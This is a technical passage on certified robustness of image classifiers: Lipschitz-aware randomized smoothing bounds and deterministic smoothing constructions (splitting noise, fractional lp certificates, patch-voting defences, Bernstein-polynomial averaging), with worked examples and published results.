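Lipschitz constant of g ≤ L · P( |z| < r/(2L) ) = L · erf( r / (2√2 · L · σ) ).

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 and gives the probability that Gaussian noise stays within a given distance. Delattre and colleagues obtain the same formula by integrating. Their printed integrals are missing some powers of r, but the result is correct.

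With little noise, nearly every noisy copy lands on the ramp, erf is close to 1, and the bound is close to L. With a lot of noise, the copies spread far beyond the ramp. Since erf(t) is close to 2t/√π for small t, the bound approaches r/(σ√(2π)), the constant that smoothing gives to any classifier. At noise levels in between, the bound is lower than both L and r/(σ√(2π)).

A second version of the bound covers the whole vector of class weights. Two vectors of non-negative weights with total r can be up to r√2 apart, so r√2 replaces r and the bound becomes L · erf( r/(2Lσ) ), where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector. This is the version to use with the radius M/(√2·L) of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The bound cannot be improved. The example Delattre and colleagues give to show this is faulty because it assigns one class more than the total weight r, but a ramp that moves weight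 from one class to another fixes it.

### The noise level with the largest gain

The natural comparison is with the better of the two simple bounds, L and r/(σ√(2π)). These are equal when

σ* = r / (L√(2π)) ≈ 0.40 · r/L,

and this is where the combined bound gains most. At smaller σ, the better simple bound is L, and the combined bound improves on it more and more as σ grows. At larger σ, the better one is r/(σ√(2π)), and the improvement shrinks again as the ramp comes to look like a jump. At σ* itself the argument of erf is √π/2, and erf(√π/2) ≈ 0.79. The combined constant is thus 21% lower than either simple one, and a radius that divides the same margin by it is about 26% larger.

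For r = 1 the gain depends only on the product Lσ:

| Lσ | Better simple bound | Constant lower by | Radius larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | L | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | L | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | L | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.4 | about equal | 20.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.5 | smoothing | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| 0.75 | smoothing | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| 1 | smoothing | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 2 | smoothing | 1.0% | 1.0% |
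| 3 | smoothing | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For Lσ above 1, the reduction is roughly 1/(24·(Lσ)²), so doubling the product cuts the gain to a quarter.

At the usual noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the largest gain requires class weights with L of about 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Weights with L = 1 would improve the constant by about 5%, 14% and 4%. Ordinary networks have much larger Lipschitz constants. Delattre and colleagues (2025) estimated local constants of 27, 25, 19 and 3.8 for ResNet-110 networks trained with noise of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If each network is smoothed at its training noise level, Lσ lies between 3 and 10, and the gain is under 0.5%. LiResNet, an architecture designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, had estimates of 11, 7.9 and 4.8 at noise of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5, which would give gains between 0.7% and 2.3%. These constants are estimates, not certified bounds, but they show the size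 of the effect. A large gain requires either a strongly constrained network or much less noise at certification than in training.

The noise level σ* is optimal only in the sense that knowing both L and σ helps most there, compared with knowing just the more useful of the two. It does not minimise the Lipschitz constant, because more noise always lowers the combined bound, and it need not give the largest certified radius.

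Comparing the two certificates "at the same margin" also assumes that noise doesn't reduce the margin. The deterministic certificate uses the base network's margin at x, while smoothing uses the average margin over noisy copies of x, and L hardly limits how much smaller that average can be. On CIFAR-10 a noisy copy is typically 55σ away from x. At σ* this is 22/L for r = 1, far enough for an L-Lipschitz weight to go from 1 to 0 and back many times. The average margin stays high only if the network has learned to classify noisy images. A 26% lead over the Lipschitz certificate can therefore disappear if the margin falls by a fifth under noise, even before accounting for sampling error.

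The 26% gain also applies to the linear radius, which is the weaker of the two smoothing radii for confident predictions. With two classes and the best case, Lσ = 0.40, the combined linear radius is about 1.59σ(p_A − p_B), compared with 1.25σ(p_A − p_B) from smoothing alone. At p_A = 0.75 the combined radius is 0.79σ, which is larger than the probit radius of 0.67σ. At p_A = 0.9 they are nearly equal, at about 1.27σ and 1.28σ, and at p_A = 0.99 the probit radius is 2.33σ against 1.56σ. Above a score of about 0.9, the probit radius is therefore larger, and computing it doesn't require knowing L. To help on confident inputs, the Lipschitz constant has to enter the bound on the probit scale.

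### Changing the total class weight

The total weight r looks like an extra way to lower the constant. Delattre and colleagues introduce it through a generalised sparsemax, which projects the raw scores onto non-negative weights that sum to r. The map subtracts the same number from every score and replaces negative results with zero, where the number is set so that the weights sum to r. Raw scores of 2, 1.2 and 0 become 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for r = 1, and 1.9, 1.1 and 0 for r = 3. The gap between the top two classes is 0.8 in the raw scores and for both values of r. For r = 0.5 the weights are 0.5, 0 and 0, so the gap falls to 0.5, because it can never exceed r.

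Setting r larger than the gaps that occur under noise loosens the bound without increasing the margin. Suppose L = 1, σ = 0.5 and the top two raw scores differ by 0.5 on every noisy copy. With r = 1, the vector version of the bound gives a constant of 0.84 and a linear radius of 0.42. With r = 0.5, the margin is still 0.5, but the constant falls to 0.52 and the radius grows to 0.68. If the gaps varied from copy to copy, the smaller r would cut off the largest of them and lower the average margin, which could offset the benefit of the smaller constant.

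The parameter r is effectively a temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the simplex map is applied. Projecting onto weights that sum to r is equivalent to dividing the raw scores by r, applying ordinary sparsemax, and multiplying the result by r. The final multiplication scales the margin and the Lipschitz constant equally, so it does not change any radius. For sparsemax, the separate temperature that Delattre and colleagues also include therefore duplicates r. For softmax, multiplying the weights by r does not affect the radius.

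The gain depends on Lσ/r, so r determines where the network falls in the table above. As r approaches 0, every noisy copy puts all its weight on its top class, and the method becomes hard voting. A large r preserves the raw gaps, and the bound approaches the network's own L. For a given L and σ, the gain is largest at r = √(2π)·Lσ, or √π·Lσ in the vector version. Delattre and colleagues used L = 5 and r = 3 in one experiment. With these values, the vector version gives σ* ≈ 0.34.

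Their paper also has a theorem for the probit scale when r ≠ 1, which bounds the slope of Φ⁻¹(g) by 1/σ times a correction that depends on both g and g/r. The formula fails when r > 1 and g exceeds 1, because Φ⁻¹(g) is then undefined. Dividing the weights by r first puts them between 0 and 1, so the usual lemma applies with constant 1/σ, and the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A/r) − Φ⁻¹(p_B/r)).

### A factor of two that does not need the assumption

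Delattre and colleagues note that, for r = 1, their bound is at most half the √(2/π)/σ bound in Salman and colleagues' first lemma. They attribute the smaller bound to the assumption that the base classifier is Lipschitz, which they call light because the Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large.

The bound does improve, but not because of the Lipschitz assumption. Centring the weights around zero already halves the constant of that lemma for every classifier with weights between 0 and 1, and the mirror-image argument does the same implicitly. Without the Lipschitz term, the limit r on the difference within a pair gives the bound (1/2σ²)·E[r|z|] = r/(σ√(2π)), which is the halved constant. The second lemma of Salman and colleagues, for the probit scale, also implies it, because the slope φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ is never more than 0.40/σ. Delattre and colleagues describe the halved bound in their appendix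 as the one without the Lipschitz assumption.

The smaller constant also applies to the standard form of smoothing, although the main text's account implies that it does not, because hard votes are not Lipschitz. At noise levels of σ* and above, the combined bound is between 50% and about 60% smaller than the old lemma's. Centring accounts for 50 percentage points of that reduction, and knowing L removes at most 21% of the remaining half, or about 10 points.

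### The Lipschitz constant on the probit scale

The erf bound gives the steepest slope that a smoothed score can have at any point. This slope occurs when the score is r/2 and x lies in the middle of the ramp. The slope must be smaller at other scores, and in 2025 Delattre and colleagues calculated the maximum slope for each score, with r = 1.

As in the proof of the probit lemma, we want the weight h that gives the steepest slope along u, among all weights between 0 and 1 whose average under noise is p. Now h must also have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Averaging h over the directions at right angles to u reduces the problem to one dimension and preserves all three conditions. The solution is again a ramp, now shifted so that its average is p. It equals 0 up to a point s₀, rises at rate L, and equals 1 from s₀ + 1/L onwards.

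The paper proves this with Pontryagin's maximum principle from control theory, treating the slope of h as a bounded control variable. The argument used for half-spaces also works and is shorter. Let h* be the ramp and k any other permitted function. Before the ramp starts, h* = 0 ≤ k, and after it ends, h* = 1 ≥ k. In between, h* rises as fast as any permitted function can, so h* − k never decreases. The difference therefore changes sign only once, from negative to positive, at some point c. So (z − c)(h* − k) is never negative, which gives E[z·h*] ≥ E[z·k] as it did for half-spaces.

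To find the position of the ramp, think of it as an even mixture of jumps located between s₀ and s₀ + 1/L. A jump at s averages to 1 − Φ_σ(s), where Φ_σ is the distribution function of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The ramp's average is the mean of these values, so s₀ has to satisfy

p = 1 − L · ∫ Φ_σ(s) ds, integrated from s₀ to s₀ + 1/L.

There is no formula for s₀, but the right-hand side falls steadily as s₀ increases, so a standard root-finding routine solves it. The slope is again L times the probability that the noise lands on the ramp. Dividing by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) converts it to the probit scale:

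slope of Φ⁻¹(g) ≤ L · [ Φ_σ(s₀ + 1/L) − Φ_σ(s₀) ] / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The right-hand side is below 1/σ for every finite L. As L grows, the ramp narrows to a jump and the right-hand side approaches 1/σ, the value for arbitrary networks.

Delattre and colleagues illustrate the theorem with L = 4 and σ = 0.12. At p = 0.5 the ramp is centred on x and runs from −0.125 to 0.125, or 1.04 standard deviations to each side. The noise lands on the ramp with probability 0.70, so the slope is 4 × 0.70 ≈ 2.81. Dividing by φ(0) ≈ 0.399 gives a constant of about 7.0. This is 15% lower than the 1/0.12 ≈ 8.3 from smoothing alone, the same reduction as the erf bound gives for Lσ = 0.48. The constant rises to 7.2 at p = 0.9 and 7.5 at p = 0.99, and approaches 8.3 as p approaches 1.

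The example favours the method because it uses noise of σ = 0.12, about a quarter of the 0.5 used to train the LiResNet from which L was taken. At σ = 0.5, the same L would give Lσ = 2 and a gain of about 1%. At σ = 0.12, sampling 100,000 noisy copies limits the ordinary probit radius to about 0.46 for any network.

The theorem also requires L to hold for the base network at all the noisy copies of x. The theorem's title can obscure this condition because "local" there refers to the smoothed score, whose slope the theorem bounds inside a ball around x. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, the noisy copies lie about 6.6 away from x, so a constant measured close to x is not enough. The paper's experiments nevertheless rely on estimated local constants, so the radii they report are not guaranteed.

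### From a slope to a radius

Because the constant varies with the score, the theorem divides the margin by the largest constant in a ball of radius ρ around x. This is safe as long as the certified radius does not exceed ρ, but conservative, because the ball also contains points where the score is higher than at x and the constant is larger.

The ramp offers a way round this. Let W(t) be the smoothed score of a ramp at a point that lies a distance t from its middle, on the higher side:

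W(t) = L · ∫ Φ_σ(s) ds, integrated from t − 1/(2L) to t + 1/(2L).

At every score, W has the steepest slope that the theorem permits, so by the chain rule W⁻¹(g(x)) can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. This is the lemma of Salman and colleagues with W in place of Φ, and it reduces to their lemma when the ramp is a jump, since W(t) is then Φ(t/σ). With two classes, the certified radius is W⁻¹(p_A), the distance from x to the middle of the worst-case ramp. No ball is needed, and no larger radius is possible given only p_A, σ and L, because the worst-case ramp changes its prediction at that distance.

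The table compares this radius with the two simpler ones for L = 4 and σ = 0.12. The radius from L alone is (p_A − ½)/L, which is valid because smoothing never increases a Lipschitz constant.

| p_A | L alone | Smoothing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.154 | 0.180 |
| 0.99 | 0.123 | 0.279 | 0.322 |
| 0.999 | 0.125 | 0.371 | 0.423 |

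As p_A rises from 0.6 to 0.999, the relative gain in radius from using the Lipschitz constant shrinks slowly, from 18% to 14%, while the absolute gain grows from 0.006 to 0.053. Delattre and colleagues conclude instead that the constant helps mainly when the classifier is unsure, and that the new radius merges with the old one at high confidence. Part of the decline they describe comes from dividing by a single constant, which is largest for confident predictions. At p_A = 0.999, dividing Φ⁻¹(p_A) by the constant at x gives a radius of only 0.404.

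Knowing L can add at most 1/(2L) to the radius. A ramp is never lower than a jump placed at its upper end, so its middle is at most half the ramp's width further from x than the boundary in the ordinary worst case. This limit is 0.125 for L = 4 and 0.026 for the ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5, whose estimated Lipschitz constant is 19.

### Two classes with different constants

With more than two classes, one has to track the leading class A and its closest rival B separately. Write g₁ and g₂ for Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), and L₁ and L₂ for the constants of the two scores on the probit scale. The 2025 paper proposes the radius

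½ · ( g₁/L₁ − g₂/L₂ ).

It offers no separate proof for this, and the formula does not follow from the theorem unless L₁ = L₂. The direct argument is the one by which Salman and colleagues derived the probit radius. A perturbation δ lowers g₁ by at most L₁‖δ‖ and raises g₂ by at most L₂‖δ‖, so A stays ahead as long as

‖δ‖ < (g₁ − g₂) / (L₁ + L₂).

The difference between the two scores has constant L₁ + L₂, so the derivation that Brau and colleagues give for the ordinary radius leads to the same result. When both constants equal 1/σ, the two formulas coincide with the probit radius. Otherwise they differ by

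(L₂ − L₁)/(2(L₁ + L₂)) · ( g₁/L₁ + g₂/L₂ ),

which can have either sign. Where it is positive, the proposed radius is larger than the proof allows.

A constructed example shows that the excess can be wrong, not just unproven. Suppose σ = 1 and class A has all the weight to the left of a flat boundary, which is 0.25 to the left of x. To the right of the boundary, B's weight rises from zero by 0.186 per unit of distance, and ten other classes share the rest equally. Under noise at x, A scores 0.40, B scores 0.10 and each of the others scores 0.05. As x moves to the right, A's score falls faster than B's rises, and B overtakes A after a distance of 0.64.

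On the probit scale, A has Lipschitz constant 1, and B's constant within the relevant ball is at most 0.71. With g₁ = −0.25 and g₂ = −1.28, the proposed formula gives a radius of 0.77, but the prediction changes within that radius. The direct formula gives 0.60, which is correct. The jump in A's weight is not Lipschitz, but replacing it with a very steep ramp satisfies the theorem's condition and hardly changes the figures.

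The error depends on the two classes having different base constants. If one value of L covers all the class weights, as in the paper's illustration, the runner-up's score is at least as far from one half as the leader's, and so has the larger probit constant. The proposed formula is then conservative in the cases computed here. For L = 4, σ = 0.12, p_A = 0.75 and p_B = 0.1, with each constant taken at x, it gives 0.136 and the direct formula gives 0.137. Using W for both classes gives (W⁻¹(p_A) − W⁻¹(p_B))/2 = 0.138, compared with 0.117 from smoothing alone.

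Separate constants are still worth using when one class is much smoother than the other. Each class then has its own function W, and the certified radius R is the distance at which the leader, falling as fast as its constant permits, meets the runner-up rising as fast as its own permits:

W_A( W_A⁻¹(p_A) − R ) = W_B( W_B⁻¹(p_B) + R ).

In the constructed example, this equation gives 0.64, exactly the distance at which B overtakes A.

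## Smoothing without sampling: constructions that give exact certificates

Computing the average over the noise exactly would remove the error probability α from a smoothing certificate and recover the part of the radius lost to sampling. No known method does this for a general network with Gaussian noise on every pixel. A ReLU network is linear on each of a huge number of regions, and the exact average is a sum of Gaussian integrals over all of them. According to Hu and colleagues, sampling takes so much computation that most evaluations have used 1,000 test images or fewer.

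The average over the noise can be computed exactly if the noise has only a few possible outcomes, the base classifier is simple enough, or the averaging takes place in a low-dimensional space. Each approach has a drawback, usually that it limits the kinds of perturbation the certificate covers.

### Why added noise needs so many copies

We can count the votes exactly by adding each noise vector from a short, fixed list to the input, but this doesn't guarantee the same prediction at x and x + δ. The noisy copies of x and x + δ are different points, and a general network can give unrelated answers at different points. A guarantee requires most of the noisy copies of x to also be noisy copies of x + δ.

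Uniform noise shows how this works. Let each coordinate of the noise be an independent number drawn uniformly from −λ to λ, so that the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. The cube around x + δ overlaps it in a box with sides 2λ − |δ_i|. The share of the first cube outside the overlap is

1 − Π (1 − |δ_i|/(2λ)) ≤ Σ |δ_i|/(2λ).

Only copies outside the overlap can change the average score, so it changes by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 length of the perturbation, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. Lee and colleagues proved this bound in 2019 for any base classifier with scores between 0 and 1. The smoothed score therefore has Lipschitz constant 1/(2λ) in the ℓ1 distance, which gives a linear radius of λ(p_A − p_B). Yang and colleagues later argued that uniform noise is the best additive noise for ℓ1 certificates.

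Image files store pixel values in steps, so one could restrict the noise to matching steps and enumerate it. With q steps between 0 and 1 (255 for ordinary images) and d coordinates, the cube contains (2λq)^d noise vectors. Suppose that we instead add vectors from any list, all equally likely, and that changing any coordinate of the image by one step moves at most a share θ of the noisy copies outside the original set of copies. The Loomis–Whitney inequality, which bounds the size of a set by the sizes of its projections along the coordinate axes, then implies that the list has at least (1/θ)^d entries. Uniform noise meets this bound exactly, with θ = 1/(2λq), so no shorter list achieves the same θ. For a unanimous vote between two classes to survive a single step, θ must be below one half, so a CIFAR-10 image would need more than 2³⁰⁷² copies, a number with 925 digits.

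### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, avoid this explosion by hiding part of each pixel value instead of adding noise to it. For every coordinate i they draw a split point s_i uniformly from 0 to 2λ. Take λ ≥ ½ first. A split point below 1 divides the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals, and the method replaces x_i by the centre of the interval that contains it:

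x̃_i = s_i/2 if x_i ≤ s_i, and x̃_i = (s_i + 1)/2 if x_i > s_i.

If s_i is 1 or more, it does not divide the range, and x̃_i is ½ whatever the pixel value. For each coordinate, the network therefore receives at most the location of the split point and the side of it on which the pixel value fell.

Now compare x with a perturbed input x′ = x + δ, using the same split points for both. The values x̃_i and x̃′_i differ only if s_i falls between x_i and x′_i, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability that at least one coordinate differs is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is the union bound. If no coordinate differs, the network receives identical inputs and gives identical scores. If some do, a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1. For the smoothed score g, it follows that

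|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ P(x̃ ≠ x̃′) ≤ Σ |δ_i|/(2λ) = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

The Lipschitz constant is 1/(2λ), as for uniform noise, so the radius is λ(p_A − p_B). For λ < ½, the method places more split points at s_i + 2λ, s_i + 4λ and so on. The probability that a split point falls between two pixel values less than 2λ apart is then the same as before.

The union bound holds no matter how the split points depend on one another. Only the distribution of each s_i matters, so one random number can determine all of them.

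Adding the same random number to every coordinate can break the ℓ1 bound, as Levine and Feizi show with two coordinates and λ = ½. Suppose the base classifier gives a score of 1 if the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The shared noise cancels in the difference, so the smoothed score is 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0 at (0.6, 0.4). These points are 0.4 apart in ℓ1, so the bound allows a change of at most 0.4, but the score changes by 1. If the coordinates share a random split point instead, the classifier receives different inputs for the two points only when the split falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. It receives identical inputs in the other 60% of cases, so the smoothed scores differ by at most 0.4.

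### A short list of evaluations

For pixel values in steps of 1/q, Levine and Feizi put the split points halfway between neighbouring values, at 1/(2q), 3/(2q) and so on up to 2λ − 1/(2q). They choose λ so that 2λq, the number of possible split points, is a whole number. Exactly q|δ_i| of these points lie between two pixel values that differ by |δ_i|, so the probability of separating the two values is still |δ_i|/(2λ).

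The method fixes a list of offsets v_i once, before training, and sets

s_i = (s_base + v_i) mod 2λ.

At test time only s_base varies. Each s_i still takes every possible value equally often, which is all the proof requires. Running the network once for each of the 2λq values of s_base therefore gives the exact smoothed scores, whereas independent split points would require (2λq)^d runs. The number of runs depends on the noise and the steps in the data, but not on the size of the image.

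The offsets come from a pseudorandom generator with a stored seed. The certificate stays valid even if an attacker knows the offsets, because the proof holds for any fixed list. Levine and Feizi tried three seeds on CIFAR-10, and the best certified accuracies at each radius differed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Identical offsets would also satisfy the proof, but when λ is large, the network's input would be a uniformly grey image in most runs. This would happen whenever the common split point was 1 or more. At the highest noise in the experiments, 2λ is about 12.1, so 92% of the runs would be affected. With varied offsets, each run contains information about a different 8% of the coordinates, or roughly 250 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

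### A worked example

Let q = 4, so that pixel values are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and let 2λ = 5/4. There are 2λq = 5 split points, and the network runs five times. The table shows one pixel value changing by one step, from ¼ to ½.

| Split point | Network input for ¼ | Network input for ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| 3/8 | 3/16 | 11/16 |
| 5/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| 7/8 | 7/16 | 7/16 |
| 9/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

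Only the split point 3/8 lies between the two values, so only one of the five runs can give a different answer.

Suppose class A wins four votes to one. The scores are p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, the Lipschitz constant is 1/(2λ) = 0.8, and the radius is 0.6/(2 × 0.8) = 0.375. Inputs change in steps of ℓ1 length 0.25, so this radius covers one step but not two. Counting votes gives the same answer. One step can switch at most one vote from A to B, which leaves A ahead three to two. Two steps, in one pixel or in two, can switch two votes and make B the winner. This certificate needs no confidence bound, whereas five random votes would certify nothing at the usual α.

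The constant 1/(2λ) is the smallest possible. With λ ≥ ½, a base classifier that outputs 1 when x̃₁ exceeds ½ has a smoothed score that rises from 0 to 1/(2λ) as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. Unlike the probit radius, the radius is not always the largest possible for given scores. If all the offsets are equal and λ > 1, the grey image contributes a constant to the smoothed score, and the remaining runs contribute at most 1/(2λ). With two classes, a score above ½ + 1/(2λ) at one input then guarantees a score above one half at every input, but the formula gives a finite radius.

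### Measured gains over sampled uniform noise

Levine and Feizi compared the exact method with sampled uniform noise on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using the same network architecture for both. They trained the networks on noisy images, with and without stability training, which penalises a network for changing its output when noise is added. For each ℓ1 radius, the table gives the highest certified accuracy, in percent, across 15 noise levels.

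| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, sampled | 70.5 | 58.4 | 43.2 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| Uniform, sampled, stability training | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| Splitting, exact | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Splitting, exact, stability training | 71.2 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

The gain, measured between the best results for each kind of noise, grows from about 1 percentage point at radius 0.5 to 9 points at radius 4. Levine and Feizi tested 500 ImageNet images at three noise levels, and the exact method did better at all three.

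Exactness explains only part of the gain. To isolate its effect, Levine and Feizi also sampled splitting noise with independent split points. At medium noise, this did about as well as sampled uniform noise and the exact version did better than both, so the advantage at that level came from exact scores. With 100,000 samples, the confidence bound lowers p_A by at most about 0.005, which reduces the radius by less than 0.07 even at the highest noise. Exact counting probably helps more by supplying the true p_B instead of the bound 1 − p_A.

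The form of the noise matters more at high noise levels. With additive noise at λ = 6, a noisy pixel value anywhere between −5 and 6 carries no information about the original, so the network must learn to ignore this whole range. Splitting noise represents the same lack of information with the single value ½. Levine and Feizi tested whether a separate denoising network could remove the difference, but a gap remained at high noise. Also at high noise, making the certificate exact helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

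The exact method is also much faster. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 3.5 for the corresponding uniform noise, it took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for sampling. The speedup is in line with the reduction in network runs, from about 100,000 to 3,091. At the lowest noise level, the exact method needs only 132 runs.

### Fractional distances

Splitting noise also gives certificates for distances that penalise many small changes more heavily than ℓ1 does. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, measure a perturbation by Σ|δ_i|^p with p between 0 and 1. The fractional ℓp distance is this sum raised to the power 1/p. For p = ½, changing one pixel value by its full range adds 1 to the sum, and changing it by a quarter of the range adds ½. As p approaches 0, the sum approaches the number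 of changed values, which is the ℓ0 distance.

The method also randomizes the spacing of the split points. With a fixed spacing Λ (the 2λ of the earlier method), the probability of separating two values grows linearly with their difference until it reaches 1 at Λ, and stays there. Mixing spacings gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. Levine and Feizi derive the mixture that makes the probability exactly |δ_i|^p/α, where α ≥ 1 controls the strength of the noise. For p = ½ and α = 1, half of the cases use Λ = 1 and the other half draw Λ from a distribution concentrated near zero. Two values that differ by 0.01 are then separated in 10% of cases, compared with 1% under ℓ1 splitting at Λ = 1. As before, the union bound gives a certified radius, here α(p_A − p_B)/2 for the sum of |δ_i|^p.

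Making the average exact takes more work, because the possible spacings now have unequal probabilities. Using one common spacing for all coordinates is simple but gives worse certificates, since the result is an average of several ℓ1 methods. Levine and Feizi instead choose probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/B, repeat each outcome the corresponding number of times, and pair up the coordinates with fixed offsets. An integer program finds probabilities close to the desired curve but never above it, which keeps the certificate exact and loses only a little information about the image. In the experiments B was 1,000α, with α up to 18, so one certificate took up to 18,000 runs.

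An ℓ1 certificate implies a fractional one, because |δ_i|^p is at least |δ_i| for changes of at most 1. The new method's certified accuracy is much higher than this conversion gives. On CIFAR-10, its best certified accuracy was 42.3% at an ℓ½ radius of 40, compared with 28.7% from the ℓ1 method, and 16.3% at a radius of 80, compared with 7.0%. These radii look large because the sum of |δ_i|^p is raised to the power 1/p. A radius of 80 corresponds to a sum of 8.9, enough to change at most eight of the 3,072 values completely. Even a unanimous vote at α = 18 certifies a radius of no more than 9² = 81. On ImageNet, one model certified many images to a radius close to 80 while classifying over half of the clean images correctly.

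At p = 0, each run either shows a pixel or hides it. Levine and Feizi found this version somewhat less accurate than the sampled method it is modelled on, but much faster and exact. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) obtains a similar guarantee by training separate models on non-overlapping groups of features, so that a changed feature affects at most one vote.

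### Voting over image regions

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies predictions against any change within one m × m square of pixels anywhere in the image, such as a sticker on a road sign. The base classifier receives one small region of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and the final prediction is the class with the most votes across regions.

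An earlier defence showed the network a random selection of scattered pixels. On MNIST its best setting kept 45 of 784 pixels, which allows about 4 × 10⁷³ selections, far too many to evaluate them all. Connected regions are few enough to evaluate exhaustively, and each is less likely to include part of an adversarial patch than the same number of scattered pixels. In an 8 × 8 image, four scattered pixels include part of a 3 × 3 patch with probability 46%, compared with 25% for a 2 × 2 block.

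The best results came from vertical bands. An image w pixels wide has w bands of width s, if bands wrap around the edge. A patch of width m touches m + s − 1 of them. In the worst case, all of their votes move from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the lead is at least 2(m + s − 1), plus one if a tie would go to the runner-up. For CIFAR-10 images, a 5 × 5 patch touches eight bands of width 4, so a lead of 17 votes is always enough. With square blocks, a patch touches (m + s − 1)² of the hw possible blocks in an image of height h.

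Because the votes are counted exactly, the network can also abstain on an uninformative region, or vote for several classes at once, without loosening any statistical bound. Allowing this raised the certificates substantially on MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the method certified 57.6% of test images and classified 83.8% of clean ones correctly. The only earlier certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues, certified 30.3% and classified 47.8% of clean images correctly. On MNIST, however, the earlier defence certified more images (60.4% compared with 52.4%). On ImageNet, region voting certified 13.9% of images against patches of 42 × 42 pixels. The best uncertified defence had about the same accuracy after Chiang and colleagues designed an attack against it.

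Region voting became one of two main families of certified patch defences, according to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). The other covers parts of the image with masks and compares the resulting predictions. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) made voting faster and more accurate by replacing the convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer. *CertMask* (2025) continues the work on masks, and *MRCert* (2026) still uses a voting method as one of its two baselines. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises the guarantees for assuming a known patch size and placement, since artefacts in medical images can be irregular or occur in several places. Voting limits the effect of a wrong size, because a slightly larger patch only raises the lead that the winning class needs.

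### Exact certificates for the ℓ2 distance

None of these methods gives useful ℓ2 certificates. A perturbation spread evenly over d coordinates is √d times as long in ℓ1 as in ℓ2, so an ℓ1 radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 4/√3072 ≈ 0.07. Changing the distribution of the split points does not help. A split point that separates two values must fall in one half or the other of the interval between them, so halving a change can at most halve the probability of separating the values, while the squared change that counts toward the ℓ2 distance falls by a factor of four.

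In 2022, Levine and Feizi listed deterministic ℓ2 certification at ImageNet scale as an open problem. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) addressed it using a Lipschitz network without smoothing, as LipNeXt did later.

Gaussian smoothing can give exact certificates if the base classifier is simple. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) uses sums of decision stumps, which are rules that compare one feature with a threshold. If the noise is independent across features, so are their contributions to the sum, and an algorithm can build up the sum's distribution one feature at a time. This gives the exact p_A and hence the exact probit radius, which can then be compared with the radius obtained by sampling. For ℓ1 certificates, the sampled radius quickly approached the exact one as the number of samples grew, but for ℓ2 a clear gap remained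 even at 100,000 samples because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1.

### Averaging in five dimensions

In *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, Kao, Ko and Lu (2020) keep a deep network but average over only a few features. Their network, a ResNet-110 in the main experiment, first reduces the image to five numbers between 0 and 1. They divide each layer's weights by their spectral norm, which is supposed to give this part of the network a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that a radius certified in feature space also holds for the image.

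A small classifier h turns the features into class scores, and the method smooths h with coin tosses. For each feature x_j, imagine n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x_j, and replace the feature by the share of heads. The average of h over all outcomes is a Bernstein polynomial:

B(x) = Σ h(k₁/n, …, k_d/n) · Π_j C(n, k_j) · x_j^(k_j) · (1 − x_j)^(n − k_j).

The sum runs over all combinations of k₁ to k_d between 0 and n, and C(n, k_j) is the number of ways to get k_j heads in n flips. Since the sum is finite, we can compute the average exactly. The noise on feature j has standard deviation √(x_j(1 − x_j)/n), so a larger n means less smoothing.

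The sum has (n + 1)^d terms for each class. With one toss per feature, this is 32 terms for five features, about a thousand for ten, and 2³⁰⁷² for a whole CIFAR-10 image. With seven tosses, five features need 32,768 terms. The Lipschitz layers are therefore essential, because they reduce the dimension while limiting how much distances can grow. Kao and colleagues left out ImageNet because the amount of computation also grows with the number of classes.

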